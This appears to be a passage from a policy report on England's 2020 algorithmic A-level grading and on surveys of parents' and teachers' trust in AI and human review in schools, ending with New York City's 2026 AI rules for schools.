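Ofqual tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject. The test generously assumed that the ranking was correct. Ofqual also found that the model was about as accurate as normal marking, measured by how often marking gives the grade a senior examiner would give. But an examiner has at least read the student's answers, whereas the model could get a grade wrong because of how other students had done in earlier years.

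### The last student in a class of 20

Suppose a school has 20 students taking A-level chemistry. Over the previous three years, 60 students took it there and three of them, or 5%, failed. This year's students have similar GCSE results to theirs, so the model predicts that 95%, or 19 students, will pass. The student ranked twentieth gets a U. Her teacher may have predicted a C, and all her work may have been at that level, but the model has no information about her work.

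Better GCSE results would hardly have helped her, because the model used GCSE results only to describe the group. In the national figures Ofqual uses as an example, students in the bottom tenth by GCSE results had a 66.5% chance of an E or better, and nearly all in the top tenth passed. If she had been in the top tenth instead, the predicted pass rate for the class would have risen by a twentieth of that difference, from 95% to about 96.7%, which is below the 97.5% the twentieth student needed.

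The national adjustment could in theory have given the student a pass, but with a predicted pass rate of 95%, her notional mark would have been halfway down the fail band. She would have passed if she had been ranked higher, but one of her classmates would then have failed.

If each student in this class of 20 had a 5% chance of failing, there would be no fails 36% of the time, even though one fail is the average and arguably the best single guess. The model fixed the number of fails at one, and the ranking determined which student failed.

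### The exception for small classes

Past results are a poor guide to a class of three, so Ofqual gave more weight to teachers' grades in small classes. It measured size with a type of average that takes account of both this year's students and those from earlier years:

effective size = 2 × this year's students × earlier students ÷ (this year's students + earlier students)

If the effective size was below 5, students got their teachers' grades. Above 15, the model's prediction alone determined how many students got each grade. Between these limits, the weight on teachers' grades fell steadily as the size increased.

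| Students this year | Students in earlier years | Effective size | Weight on teachers' grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 100% |
| 8 | 24 | 12 | 30% |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 0% |

Since teachers' grades were generous, students in small classes tended to do better. Ofqual expected this. It could have kept the national results level by marking down students in larger classes, but decided this would be unfair to them.

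The effect varied a lot by subject. About 70% of the schools and colleges that offered German had classes small enough to keep their teachers' grades, compared with 9% for maths. In Latin, where the figure was 72%, the share of A* grades was 19 percentage points above the national prediction.

### The results of 13 August

Ofqual published the full method on 13 August 2020, the day students received their A-level results. Of the 718,276 grades, 58.7% were the same as the grade the teacher had submitted, 2.2% were higher and 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower. Roughly 25,000 were lower by two grades or more.

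Ofqual emphasised that 96.4% of grades were within one grade of the teacher's, but a difference of one grade can be enough to lose a student a university place. Results as a whole were better than in 2019, with 27.6% of entries getting an A or better, up from 25.2%, but many students did worse than their teachers had expected.

The improvement was uneven across types of school:

| Type of school or college | A or better, 2019 | A or better, 2020 | Change in percentage points |
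|---|---|---|---|
| Private schools | 43.9% | 48.6% | +4.7 |
| Comprehensives | 19.8% | 21.8% | +2.0 |
| Academies | 23.6% | 25.3% | +1.7 |
| Selective state schools | 36.0% | 37.2% | +1.2 |
| Sixth-form and further education colleges | 20.5% | 20.8% | +0.3 |

Private schools gained the most in percentage points. Relative to their 2019 results, though, private schools and comprehensives both improved by about a tenth. Colleges clearly did worst, as their results hardly improved.

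In a written statement to MPs published on 2 September, Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, acknowledged that the exception for small classes had helped private schools in particular and disadvantaged larger schools and colleges (Ofqual, 2020). He said that the model still reduced private schools' relative advantage overall compared with using teachers' grades alone, and that Ofqual's analysis had found no widening of the attainment gap between groups of students.

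Despite these averages, an excellent student at a school with poor past results could still get too low a grade. Taylor said Ofqual had known about this problem and estimated that it affected about 0.2% of grades, which would be around 1,400 A-level grades. Ofqual could not tell in advance which ones needed changing, so it relied on appeals to find them.

### Was there a human in the loop?

Ofqual (2020) argued in a privacy statement that the grades were not solely automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, which then still applied in Britain. Teachers had decided the grades and rankings they submitted, and the model could not change the rankings. Exam board officers would also review the outcomes, investigate any that looked anomalous, and decide whether to approve or reject the awards.

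People were involved before and after the calculation, but neither group had everything that meaningful involvement requires. Teachers knew the students and their work but had no authority over the final grades. The officers could reject awards, but they were checking whether the model worked properly for a subject or a school. Ofqual's description of the process includes no stage at which somebody compared a student's grade with her work and could change it. An officer who looked into the U in the chemistry class would have found that the model had worked as designed.

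Ofqual's argument is most convincing for the smallest classes, where the teacher's grade was the final grade, and weaker for the rest. Ranking students does take professional judgement, and the model could not have assigned grades without the rankings. But a teacher who ranks a student last has judged only that the others are better, not that the student deserves to fail. On the eve of results day, Ofqual told students in its *Response to the Secretary of State's announcement of 12 August 2020* (2020) that teachers' judgements lay behind every grade, either wholly or in combination with statistics. That was accurate, but families could easily have thought that teachers had more influence than they did.

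When the results came out, the ICO did not publicly decide whether the grading involved automated decision-making. In a statement quoted by Computer Weekly, it repeated Ofqual's position that none took place when the boards applied the model. It told students to take any concerns to the exam boards first. It also said that organisations must use personal data fairly even when decisions are not automated.

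The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticised this response in *Potential data protection challenges to A-level results* (2020), pointing out that the ICO's account seemed to conflict with the privacy statement, where Ofqual had acknowledged "automated elements as well as human elements". The conflict may only be in the wording, since a process can have automated elements without being solely automated. More importantly in practice, the firm also noted that if the grades were solely automated, students might have had a right to ask Ofqual directly to reconsider them or make a new decision with a person involved. Ofqual's own arrangements gave them no such right.

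The campaign group Foxglove threatened to sue before the results came out. Its slogan, according to Statewatch's *UK legal action threatened over algorithm used to grade teenagers exams* (2020), was "Grade the student, not the school". A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons was more cautious and thought the outcome could depend on how much humans were involved, including in appeals.

Ofqual withdrew the grades before a court could rule. The ICO told PrivSec Report that its enquiries were continuing, but there were no longer any calculated grades that could keep a student from getting a place. Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, which interprets a newer law, the grades in larger classes would probably count as solely automated.

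### Appeals and the withdrawal

Only a school or college could appeal, so a student who wanted to challenge a grade first had to persuade her school. According to Ofqual's privacy statement, schools could appeal if they thought the exam boards had not applied the model correctly. This would not have helped the student in the chemistry class, because the model had been applied correctly to her grade. Ofqual did intend appeals to help strong students at historically weak schools, but those students would have had little time before university admissions deadlines.

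The rules also changed during the week of the results:

- **12 August:** The Education Secretary announced that students could use a valid mock exam result in an appeal.
- **13 August:** Students received their A-level grades.
- **15 August:** Ofqual published conditions for using mock results. Later the same day it announced that its board was reviewing the policy, in Ofqual's *Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020* (2020).
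- **17 August:** Ofqual announced that students would get either their teacher's grade or the calculated grade, whichever was higher.

The last announcement also covered GCSEs, according to FE News' *Ofqual Guide to GCSE results 2020* (2020). GCSE students had not yet received their results, so they never saw a lower calculated grade.

Disappointed students could also have taken an exam in the autumn. Taylor later conceded that this option had been little use to many of them, because schools had stayed closed longer than expected and nobody had made sure that universities would hold their places.

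The withdrawal helped every student whose grade the model had lowered, but it also brought back the inflated and inconsistent grades that the model was supposed to prevent. At least 37.7% of A-level entries now got an A or better, up by half from 2019, and students at schools that graded strictly lost out to those at schools that graded generously.

Outsiders had little time to find the model's weaknesses before the results. Robert Halfon (2020), the chair of the House of Commons Education Committee, recalled that the committee had asked Ofqual on 7 July to publish the model immediately. Ofqual (2020) replied to Halfon on 6 August that it had explained the principles but would not publish the complete method until results day, because students might work out their results early or wrongly believe that they had. Ofqual could have reduced this risk by publishing the formulas without any school's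 data. A student would still have known roughly how her school had done in the past, but not her place in the ranking.

Ofqual was later asked for the share of grades the model had raised or lowered at each A-level provider, but did not release the figures. In August 2021 the ICO ordered it to do so (ICO, *Ofqual*, 2021), and the order went to appeal.

### How students, parents and teachers reacted

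Before the results, the plan had wide support. Taylor told MPs that 89% of respondents to Ofqual's consultation agreed with its aims for the statistical adjustment, and that all the teaching unions had backed the approach. Within days of the results, students were protesting against "the algorithm", and their protest slogan became the title of the introduction to Pénicaud (2022), in *Responsible use of algorithms in the public sector*. Headteachers called for an inquiry, and the statistics regulator began a review after the Royal Statistical Society asked for one, according to Tes.

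Taylor apologised for the distress caused to students and their parents and for the problems caused to teachers. The apology is evidence that some parents were upset, but it does not show how many, or whether they blamed the algorithm, the government or their child's school.

Taylor thought the mood changed because people readily accept a policy as fair overall, but see it differently once it affects them individually. Students would not accept a lower grade based on rankings and predictions when they had never had the chance to sit the exam. He concluded that a better algorithm would not have made the results much more acceptable. He had an interest in this conclusion because he chaired the organisation that designed the algorithm. But Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also withdrew similar models that summer, which gives it some support.

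The consultation shows that support for an automated system's aims can be a poor guide to whether parents will trust the system. People who approve of consistent grades have not necessarily agreed that their own child should fail because of the school's past results.

### The International Baccalaureate

Students on the International Baccalaureate (IB) Diploma, a qualification offered in more than 150 countries, had a similar experience a month earlier. The organisation that runs the diploma had also cancelled its exams, and it calculated grades from coursework, teachers' predictions and what it called "school context", which included the results of earlier students at the school. O'Hare and Amparbeng write in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures* that the organisation did not disclose how much weight each of these had. Privacy International's *International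 Baccalaureate grade-predicting algorithm reinforces historical inequalities* reports that the organisation denied its model was an algorithm.

For the International Baccalaureate, unlike in England, external examiners had marked each student's coursework before the adjustment, so a person had assessed the student's own work. The results still dismayed thousands of students and teachers. In Norway, graduates and their parents wrote to the government to express concern and distress (Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research, *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model*, 2020). A group of students and parents hired lawyers to challenge the results (Tes, *Lawyers challenge International Baccalaureate results*, 2020).

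On 8 August 2020 Norway's data protection authority issued a draft decision ordering the organisation to redo the grades. The authority relied on the GDPR's general requirements, not on whether a person had been involved. Personal data, including grades, must be accurate, and the authority considered these grades inaccurate because they predicted exam results instead of reflecting each student's academic level. It also thought that basing them on how other students at the same school had done was unfair, and objected that students could not find out how the organisation had calculated their grades.

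The Norwegian argument was more promising than the one made in England. Ofqual could answer an Article 22 complaint by pointing to the involvement of teachers and exam board officers, but their involvement would not have made a grade more accurate. The weakness of the Norwegian argument is that every grade, including one from an ordinary exam, is an imperfect estimate of a student's level, and the authority did not have to say how much error is acceptable.

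The organisation then reviewed its results and raised some grades without lowering any. Its lawyers denied that it had broken the GDPR and, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020), argued that the British regulator should handle the case because the relevant work took place in the UK. The draft decision is therefore good evidence of how one regulator understood the law, but not a binding precedent.

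### Confidence in exams after 2020

Ofqual regularly commissions a survey of how people in England see A levels and GCSEs. It combines answers to eight questions, on matters such as trust, standards and the accuracy of marking, into a score from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral. Ofqual's *Perceptions of GCSEs, A levels, and Applied General qualifications in England* (2026) gives these scores for A levels in the five most recent surveys, the last of which took place in November and December 2025:

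| Group | Wave 19 | Wave 20 | Wave 21 | Wave 22 | Wave 23 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 3.57 | 3.66 | 3.59 | 3.72 | 3.63 |
| Young people | 3.53 | 3.75 | 3.54 | 3.74 | 3.58 |
| Teachers | 3.71 | 3.79 | 3.68 | 3.80 | 3.74 |
| Headteachers | 3.75 | 3.90 | 3.71 | 3.86 | 3.80 |

All five surveys came after the 2020 grades, so they cannot show whether confidence fell that summer, but it did not keep falling afterwards. All four groups were on the positive side of neutral in every survey, and parents' confidence was slightly higher in the latest survey than in the first. Their confidence in GCSEs was just as steady, between 3.54 and 3.61. The latest survey included only 259 parents, so small changes in their scores mean little, although the fall in their A-level score from wave 22 to wave 23 was statistically significant. That fall came five years after the algorithm and is unlikely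 to have much to do with it.

A fall in confidence in A levels between 2019 and 2021 would be hard to attribute to the algorithm, because several other events could each have caused it. Students had missed months of school, and their exams had been cancelled. The government had publicly reversed its decision on grades, and withdrawing the algorithm had raised them so much that employers and universities might reasonably have trusted them less. The government then cancelled the 2021 exams as well and used teachers' grades.

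The calculated grades seem to have been the main trigger for the immediate anger, since students had known for five months that there would be no exams, and the largest protests came after they saw their grades but before the grades were withdrawn. It is less clear whether people objected to the algorithm or to the lower grades. Exam boards routinely lower the marks that generous teachers give for coursework, and a human panel that had lowered 281,000 grades without looking at any work might have been just as unpopular. Similarly, many students were angry about their IB results even though examiners had marked their coursework.

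The exception for small classes could have helped to separate these causes. Students in the smallest classes lived through the same pandemic, cancelled exams and public reversal as other students, but received their teachers' grades from the start. If their parents had kept more confidence in A levels than the parents of students in larger classes, that would have been evidence that the algorithm itself had damaged confidence. The comparison would have been imperfect because small classes are more common in private schools and in subjects such as Latin. Ofqual's published confidence scores for parents are not broken down by class size.

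## What surveys show about parents' and teachers' trust

Ofqual's confidence scores cannot show how the 2020 algorithm affected parents' trust, but other pollsters have asked parents directly about AI. Most of their questions are about whether AI belongs in schools or who may have a child's data. A few are about AI marking, and almost none are about decisions that software makes without a person involved. This makes it hard to test the claim that parents are losing trust because nobody reviews automated decisions.

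### AI in schools generally

Polls on AI in schools can seem to contradict each other. The National Parents Union, an American network of parent organisations, surveyed 1,528 parents of public school pupils from 7 to 11 September 2026, and 77% wanted schools to teach pupils to use AI tools effectively (Rubin, *Survey*). Two months later, *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools* (Terry, 2026) reported that 56% of American parents wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI completely, and that another quarter wanted it reduced.

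A parent can hold both views, for example by wanting schools to teach pupils about chatbots without using them in lessons. In the September poll, 71% of parents supported banning pupils from using AI chatbots throughout the school day. The National Parents Union's *Where parents actually stand on AI* (2026) nevertheless concludes that parents don't want bans, and describes the people who do as "a rounding error". Its evidence is that 1% of parents want no screen time for learning and 11% want to ban screens up to second grade, which doesn't show how many would ban chatbots.

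The Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, found that parents supported pausing AI in schools by three to one. Hayden interprets this in *Parents support pausing AI in schools by 3 to 1* as a demand for safety and academic success, not as a rejection of all new technology. British parents seem more optimistic. In a poll published by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, 47% thought AI would enhance teaching and support, and 23% thought it would diminish them.

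Most of these survey findings are about pupils using AI, and they provide little evidence of whether parents trust schools to use it for decisions. For example, a parent who wants chatbots out of the classroom may be content for software to score a state test.

### AI's access to a child's data

American parents are more united about giving AI software access to student data. *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds* (Prothero, 2025) reports that nearly 70% of parents did not favour letting it see students' personal information, such as grades and test results. The figure comes from the June 2025 edition of an annual poll by the educators' association PDK, and covers only the parents in a random sample of 1,005 adults. If about a quarter of the adults were parents, the margin of error would be roughly six percentage points, so a clear majority of parents did not favour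 such access, but the exact share is uncertain.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital rights group, surveyed 1,018 parents of students in grades 6 to 12, 806 teachers of those grades and 1,030 high-school students between June and August 2025. *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025) reports that 69% of the parents worried about the privacy and security of the data that schools collect, compared with 49% of the students and 35% of the teachers.

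Parents with more experience of AI worry more about some of its risks and less about others. Those who often had conversations with chatbots were more worried about student privacy than those who never did (76% compared with 65%), but less worried that such conversations would weaken their child's academic skills (57% compared with 68%).

The CDT also asked parents whether particular uses of data or technology concerned them, and asked teachers whether their schools had adopted these uses:

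| Use | Teachers reporting it | Parents concerned about it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting which students may drop out or are ready for college | 61% | 56% |
| Predicting which students may commit a crime or act of violence | 20% | 68% |
| Tracking students' location through devices or digital hall passes | 34% | 67% |
| Detecting weapons at the school entrance | 36% | 43% |

A parent who worries about dropout predictions may object to the data collection, the label, or staff accepting the label without checking it. The survey question does not distinguish between these objections because it leaves out who acts on the prediction. Fewer parents worry about weapons detection, which suggests that the purpose matters to them. They may also be picturing a gunman whom the system stops rather than a student like Taki Allen, whom police handcuffed after a false alarm.

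Many parents do not know what software their child's school uses. In the same surveys, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitored students' online activity, but only half of parents did. A quarter of parents said their child's school did not monitor it, and another quarter were unsure. Parents can't lose trust over software they have never heard of, so a lack of complaints may only mean that the school has told them little.

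The National Parents Union's (2026) earlier poll surveyed 1,527 parents of public school pupils from 28 May to 1 June 2026. It found that 87% thought schools that share a child's information or assignments with AI should tell parents, and 84% thought schools should disclose whether and how staff use AI, for example in grading.

### AI marking

The most useful survey questions about marking come from England. YouGov's *Perceptions of AS/A level, GCSE and Applied General qualifications in England* (2020) reports a survey of 2,251 people, conducted for Ofqual, whose respondents included teachers, young people, employers and 259 parents. Only 26% said they would be happy for AI to mark GCSE and A-level exams. But 42% said they would be happy for it to check the accuracy of marking, according to Tes.

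The same people answered both questions, so the 16-point difference cannot come from different samples. If AI checks the marking, a person has presumably marked the script, so the difference may show how much people value a human marker. It is an imperfect measure because checking may sound less important than marking, and the question about marking did not rule out an examiner reviewing the AI's marks afterwards.

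About 60% of teachers and 58% of headteachers opposed AI marking, while young people were the most favourable group, with 36% in support according to Tes. The YouGov report gives 26% for young people, but this is probably a mistake, because 26% was the overall average and the report also describes young people as more favourable than every other group.

A later poll is less clear about the role of a person. YouGov surveyed 2,221 adults for Cambridge University Press and Assessment, which runs an exam board. Tes' *Most adults are against teachers using AI to mark coursework* (2025) reports that 62% opposed teachers using AI to mark coursework and 27% supported it. Some respondents may have imagined a teacher checking every mark, and others a teacher copying marks from a chatbot. The two biggest concerns about AI in education were errors and a loss of human interaction. A careful reviewer could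 do more to prevent errors than to preserve human interaction.

Parents accept AI marking more readily when the stakes are lower. Researchers working for the UK government held discussions with 72 parents and 36 pupils in February and March 2024. *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2024) reports that participants generally accepted AI for marking classwork and class tests, but not exams. They feared that a wrong exam mark could harm a child's prospects.

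In the CDT survey, 45% of U.S. teachers reported using AI grading tools. These tools range from software that scores multiple-choice quizzes to software that drafts essay grades, so the figure does not show how often software determines the grade.

### Decisions made without a person

To find out whether parents object to solely automated decisions, a pollster would have to ask about the same decision with and without a person who can change it. None of the published questions from the CDT, Ofqual or the National Parents Union does this. Several come close but leave the person's role unclear:

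| Pollster or source | Question | Result | What the question says about a person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, for Ofqual | Would you be happy for AI to mark exams? | 26% yes | Nothing about a later check |
| Tes, on the same survey | Would you be happy for AI to check marking? | 42% yes | Implies that a person marks first |
| Tes, on the Cambridge poll | Should teachers use AI to mark coursework? | 27% in favour | A teacher uses the tool, but may not check its marks |
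| Laird and colleagues | Are you concerned about schools predicting dropout or college readiness? | 56% of parents concerned | Nothing about who acts on the prediction |
| National Parents Union | Should schools disclose staff use of AI, including for grading? | 84% of parents yes | Staff use AI, but may not decide |

The National Parents Union's *Protected, Not Restricted* (2026), a set of slides about the May poll, recommends that parents demand "human review" when schools use AI for vulnerable pupils, such as those with disabilities. The organisation did not ask parents in the poll whether they agreed with its recommendation.

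The UK government's discussions are more informative because the organisers asked directly how much human oversight people wanted. Participants wanted a person involved at every step. They wanted teachers to check the materials, marks and feedback that AI produces, and a teacher or external marker to assess any test or exam that AI has marked. Parents were unsure about AI helping to decide what support a pupil needs. Those who accepted it wanted a teacher to monitor the tool and sign off its output.

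One of the participants' reasons was that they assumed an AI system's mistake would be harder to correct than a teacher's, because a parent or pupil can talk to the teacher. For these parents, a reviewer they could not reach might not solve this problem, even if that reviewer was good at finding errors. If so, an exam board would need to offer both a check before results are released and a person parents can contact afterwards.

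The discussions lasted four to six hours, so participants had time to learn about AI and change their minds. But the sample was 72 parents from three English cities, so it cannot show how common a view is among parents nationally. The organisers also showed participants material about the risks of AI, including bias. Concern about unsupervised AI was particularly strong afterwards, so some of the demand for oversight may reflect that material. One parent, however, pointed out that bias already exists and might be easier to correct in AI than in a person.

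### Where teachers differ from parents and students

Teachers are less concerned than parents about some uses of AI in American classrooms. In the CDT surveys, 72% of parents but only 43% of teachers thought parents should be able to opt their child out of classroom AI tools. Parents were also 8 to 17 percentage points more likely than teachers to worry about each of five problems, including inaccurate information and companies' access to student data.

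In England, by contrast, teachers were among the strongest opponents of AI marking. The two results are from different countries and five years apart, but they are compatible. Teachers keep control of classroom tools they choose, while software that marks exams may replace their judgement or an examiner's job, and parents have little control over either.

Surveys more often ask teachers whether they use AI than whether they should keep the final decision. Ipsos (2026) found that 62% of American school teachers had used AI to help with their work, most commonly for study guides, quizzes and other classroom materials. This shows that many teachers accept AI as an assistant, but not that they would accept an automated grade they could not change.

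Many teachers also lack the training to make a meaningful final decision. Only 17% of teachers in the CDT survey said their training had covered how to monitor and check AI systems, for example by reviewing AI-assigned grades. Rubin reports that in another 2026 survey, by the teachers' group Educators for Excellence, 37% said they had received adequate training for their own use of AI. A district should therefore find out whether its teachers know how to review automated decisions before it promises parents that they will.

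British teaching unions want educators to have a central role in decisions about AI, from national policy to the classroom. The NEU's *Parents back unions’ urgent call to make education staff central to AI* reports that 80% of parents trust educators to make decisions about AI in education, compared with 56% who trust government and regulators. The unions have an interest in this result, but it is consistent with the government's discussions, in which parents trusted schools most because schools already protect pupils and do not primarily seek profit. However, these findings concern decisions about which AI to use and how, and a parent who trusts a headteacher to choose marking software might still want a person to read her son's essay.

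A teacher's involvement does not always reassure families. In the CDT surveys, half of parents and 49% of students agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing their job. Some parents may feel the same way about a teacher who approves a grade that software suggested.

Overall, 31% of students worried that an AI tool would treat them unfairly. The figure was 39% among students with a formal support plan for a disability and 25% among the rest. But just under two-thirds of students with these plans, and a similar share of their parents, liked the idea of AI helping special education teachers to develop the plans. The question's wording left the teacher in charge, which may have increased support, but the pollsters did not test a version without the teacher.

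### Experiments on who decides

Experiments can isolate the effect of a human decision-maker by describing the same decision to everyone and changing only who made it. In *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee did this with workplace decisions. Participants judged an algorithm to be as fair and trustworthy as a manager when it assigned tasks or set schedules, but less so when it hired people or evaluated their work.

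If the same pattern applies in education, parents might accept software that matches children to schools by distance but object to software that marks essays, because they may doubt that an algorithm can judge the quality of somebody's work.

University admissions may be an exception. Marcinkowski, Kieslich and colleagues found in *Implications of AI (Un-)Fairness in Higher Education Admissions* (2020) that students at a German university rated admission by an algorithm as fairer than admission by people. One possible reason is that students suspect people of favouritism, which would fit Paul Newton's argument that the public minds partiality more than random error.

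What people say about AI can also differ from how they treat its output. The Greek teachers whom Goulas and colleagues studied thought less of the AI than of a human colleague, but did not correct its wrong marks more thoroughly. Similarly, a parent could express distrust in a survey and still accept every score, because appealing takes effort.

None of these three studies set out to sample parents or measured how much parents' trust rises when a reviewer checks the software's decision, so schools can't use them to estimate the size of that effect when planning. Their results also differ in direction, so it is unwise to assume that parents always prefer a person.

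### Has trust fallen?

To show that trust has fallen, pollsters need to put the same question to similar people at least twice. The clearest measured decline is in the PDK poll, among all adults and not parents alone:

| Use of AI | Support in 2024 | Support in 2025 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers preparing lesson plans | 62% | 49% | −13 |
| Tutoring | 65% | 60% | −5 |
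| Students preparing homework | 43% | 38% | −5 |

If both samples had about 1,000 people, the margin of error on each change would be about four points. The fall for lesson plans is much too large to be chance, but the other two changes are only just outside the margin. A different organisation ran the 2025 poll, which could account for part of the change. Prothero also reports that many people did not feel strongly about these uses, so opinions could change again.

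Support for AI tutoring fell less than support for teachers preparing lessons with AI, and it remained the highest of the three uses in the poll. The lack of a human decision-maker does not explain this pattern well. A teacher can change or discard anything AI suggests for a lesson, whereas an AI tutor talks to the student directly. If people had turned against AI because it acts without a person, support for tutoring should have fallen more. But none of the three uses is a decision about a student, so distrust of automated marks or sanctions may still have grown.

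The CDT has asked parents about the privacy and security of student data since the 2019–20 school year, and about 60% or more were worried each time. Many parents were therefore worried before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their concern has not grown steadily since then, and the 2025 figure of 69% was below an earlier peak of 73%.

Confidence in exams in England has not shown a lasting fall since 2020 either. Ofqual reports that in late 2025 people were more likely than a year earlier to agree that GCSEs and A levels are marked accurately. About half considered the system of reviews and appeals fair, a share that was broadly stable. These results suggest that general unease about AI has not spread to exams. But exam boards in England are not allowed to use AI as the sole marker, so the results cannot show what would happen to confidence if they were. A similar series of surveys in Texas,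 where software alone scores most essays, would test this better.

American parents still rely heavily on schools' judgements. In the National Parents Union's May poll, 72% said they knew whether their child was on track from report cards and grades on assignments, and 56% from what teachers had told them. Only 46% mentioned statewide tests, although parents who left them out may just find grades more useful. 78% of parents graded their child's school A or B on giving them a clear picture of students' progress. One poll can't show a trend, but these figures make a general collapse of trust seem unlikely.

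About 10% of teachers in the CDT survey said that an AI system had harmed their school's trust with the community in the 2024–25 school year. Teachers who used AI in many ways were several times as likely to report this as those who hardly used it. Heavier use may cause more problems, but teachers who know more about AI may also notice more of them. The CDT asked teachers about this, not parents, and the question did not establish whether a person had reviewed the system's output.

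The claim that parents' trust is eroding is plausible for some schools but unproven in general. American adults became more sceptical of several uses of AI between 2024 and 2025, but this does not show that parents rely less on a school's decisions about their child.

### Is missing human review the cause?

Other worries about AI are much better documented. More than six in ten parents in the CDT survey feared that regular conversations with AI would weaken skills such as writing and critical thinking. In Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI*, based on a nationally representative panel of 720 respondents, over a quarter of parents named academic honesty as their main concern about AI in their middle or high-school child's education. In the UK government's discussions, the main worries were overreliance on AI, the loss of skills and less contact with teachers.

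Screen time seems to be a weaker explanation for distrust of schools. In the National Parents Union's May poll, 75% of parents wanted a daily limit on screen time for learning, but 74% thought their own child's school used computers and tablets about the right amount. Only 17% thought it used them too much.

This does not prove that human review matters little to parents, because they can't choose a worry the pollster leaves off the list. The worries may also overlap. A parent who objects to an AI company having her daughter's records might be less concerned if a teacher decided how to use the results, or she might object just as strongly. Human review can correct a wrong mark, but it does nothing about data a company already holds or skills a student never learned.

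A survey experiment could separate review from privacy fairly cheaply. Pollsters would describe the same automated exam mark to 1,600 parents and vary two details at random:

- whether an examiner checks the mark and can change it, or nobody does
- whether the software uses only the essay, or also the student's school record

About 800 parents would read each version of each detail, so the margin of error on a difference would be roughly five percentage points. Suppose 55% of parents trusted the mark when an examiner reviewed it and 35% when no one did. Suppose also that 48% trusted it when the software used only the essay and 42% when it also used the record. Review would then raise trust by 20 points, and the extra data would lower it by six. If the extra data had the larger effect instead, a school that wanted to regain trust should limit its data collection before hiring reviewers.

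The pollsters should also ask what parents would do, for example whether they would accept the mark or request a second reading. They could then ask the same questions of parents whose children had just received real results. England's calculated grades had wide support in principle but lost it when students saw their own grades.

Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would measure trust in a promise of review, so the board would have to test separately whether its reviewers catch errors.

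## How parents in New York City and New Mexico responded to AI in schools

In 2026, parents in New York City and New Mexico were reacting to AI software that their children already used, rather than to survey questions about AI. New York City's rules allowed only people to grade students and make other decisions about them. In New Mexico, software scored young children's reading, and teachers did not have to check the scores.

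### New York's guidance and the objections

On 24 March 2026, New York City Public Schools (2026) released its first guidance on AI for school staff, with a "traffic light" system that sorted uses by risk. Staff could use AI to brainstorm, draft routine messages and format documents, but not to grade work, counsel students, monitor behaviour or write special education plans. Kamar Samuels, the school system's chancellor, argued that AI could save teachers time to spend with students.

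Families and staff had until 8 May to comment. Thomas Sheppard, who led a subcommittee on parent engagement in the school system's data privacy working group, welcomed the guidance. But he said the community did not fully understand how AI works or what happens to the data it collects.

Parents also objected to uses of AI other than grading. *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels* (2026) is the New York City Mayor's Office's transcript of the 2 September event where the city announced a stricter policy. In it, Council Member Rita Joseph thanked parents and advocates for signing petitions and filling officials' inboxes. Council Member Lincoln Restler said dozens of parents had complained to him in the previous year because their children were "talking into AI programs to learn how to read". He said the teachers and the principal did not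 want the program either.

Parents would have struggled to find out which AI tools the city's schools used. A reporter at the press conference said the city had no list of them earlier in the summer. Mayor Zohran Mamdani replied that the city had now listed the products it would discontinue and the five it would allow. He acknowledged that AI had entered many classroom products "sometimes without meaningful guardrails or oversight".

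### What the city now allows and forbids

Parents and advocates had asked for a two-year moratorium, and the city agreed to one year. According to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026), students from the city's classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade may not use generative AI, which creates text, images or other content. The ban covers nearly 600,000 students, about two-thirds of the total. The city also said it would stop using more than 38 programs or switch off their AI features. One of these was Amira, the reading program at the centre of the dispute in New Mexico.

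Up to 50,000 high-school students may use one of five approved programs under a teacher's supervision. All high-school students must take two short lessons on how AI works and what its risks are. Students with disabilities keep their assistive technology, and students learning English keep tools such as translation apps.

New York City Public Schools' current policy still lets staff use approved AI tools for lesson planning and administration. It bars AI from grading, behaviour monitoring, and "placement, promotion, graduation, and other decisions about students". Qualified professionals must write special education documents, and only qualified staff may provide counselling. Samuels said the rules for teachers had not changed since March.

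The ban on using AI for decisions is broader than a ban on basing decisions solely on a score, but how it applies to decision support is unclear. For example, a counsellor might read a dropout prediction, talk to the student and then recommend a different course. One could argue that AI had no part in the decision because the counsellor made it, or that the prediction started the process. Under the policy, AI may assist educators but does not replace their professional judgement, which is consistent with both readings.

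A parent would also find it hard to tell whether a teacher had followed the rule. When reporters asked about enforcement, Mamdani said the city trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to comply. Parents with concerns can contact the school or one of the local bodies that represent families, but the policy sets out no procedure for asking another person to review a grade that may have come from a chatbot.

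New York City reviews software before schools may use it, but the review currently covers only data privacy and security, not bias, equity or whether a tool helps students learn. A program could therefore pass even if it regularly made errors in recognizing the speech of children with a particular accent. The city has promised a wider review that includes evidence of effectiveness and feedback from users. A coalition that includes parents, students, educators and technology experts is due to recommend future rules in April 2027.

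### Why New York is weak evidence about automated decisions

Mamdani said that the September policy reflected what parents, students and educators had told the city since March. By then, the city had barred AI from grading, so a promise that people would make the decisions was apparently not enough to win these parents' trust.

However, some of the complaints may have come before the guidance, since Restler was describing the previous year. Some parents may not have known about the rule on grading, or may have doubted that schools would follow it. Petition signers are also not a representative sample of parents, and the accounts from the press conference come from politicians who supported the moratorium.

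More importantly, the moratorium is about students using AI. A rule that a teacher must decide every grade does not address the objection of a mother who does not want her six-year-old to practise reading with AI. The rule may even have reassured parents about grading, leaving them little reason to complain about it. New York therefore shows that having humans make decisions does not settle every objection to AI, but it provides little evidence of how parents would react if software decided alone.

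### Software that scores young children's reading

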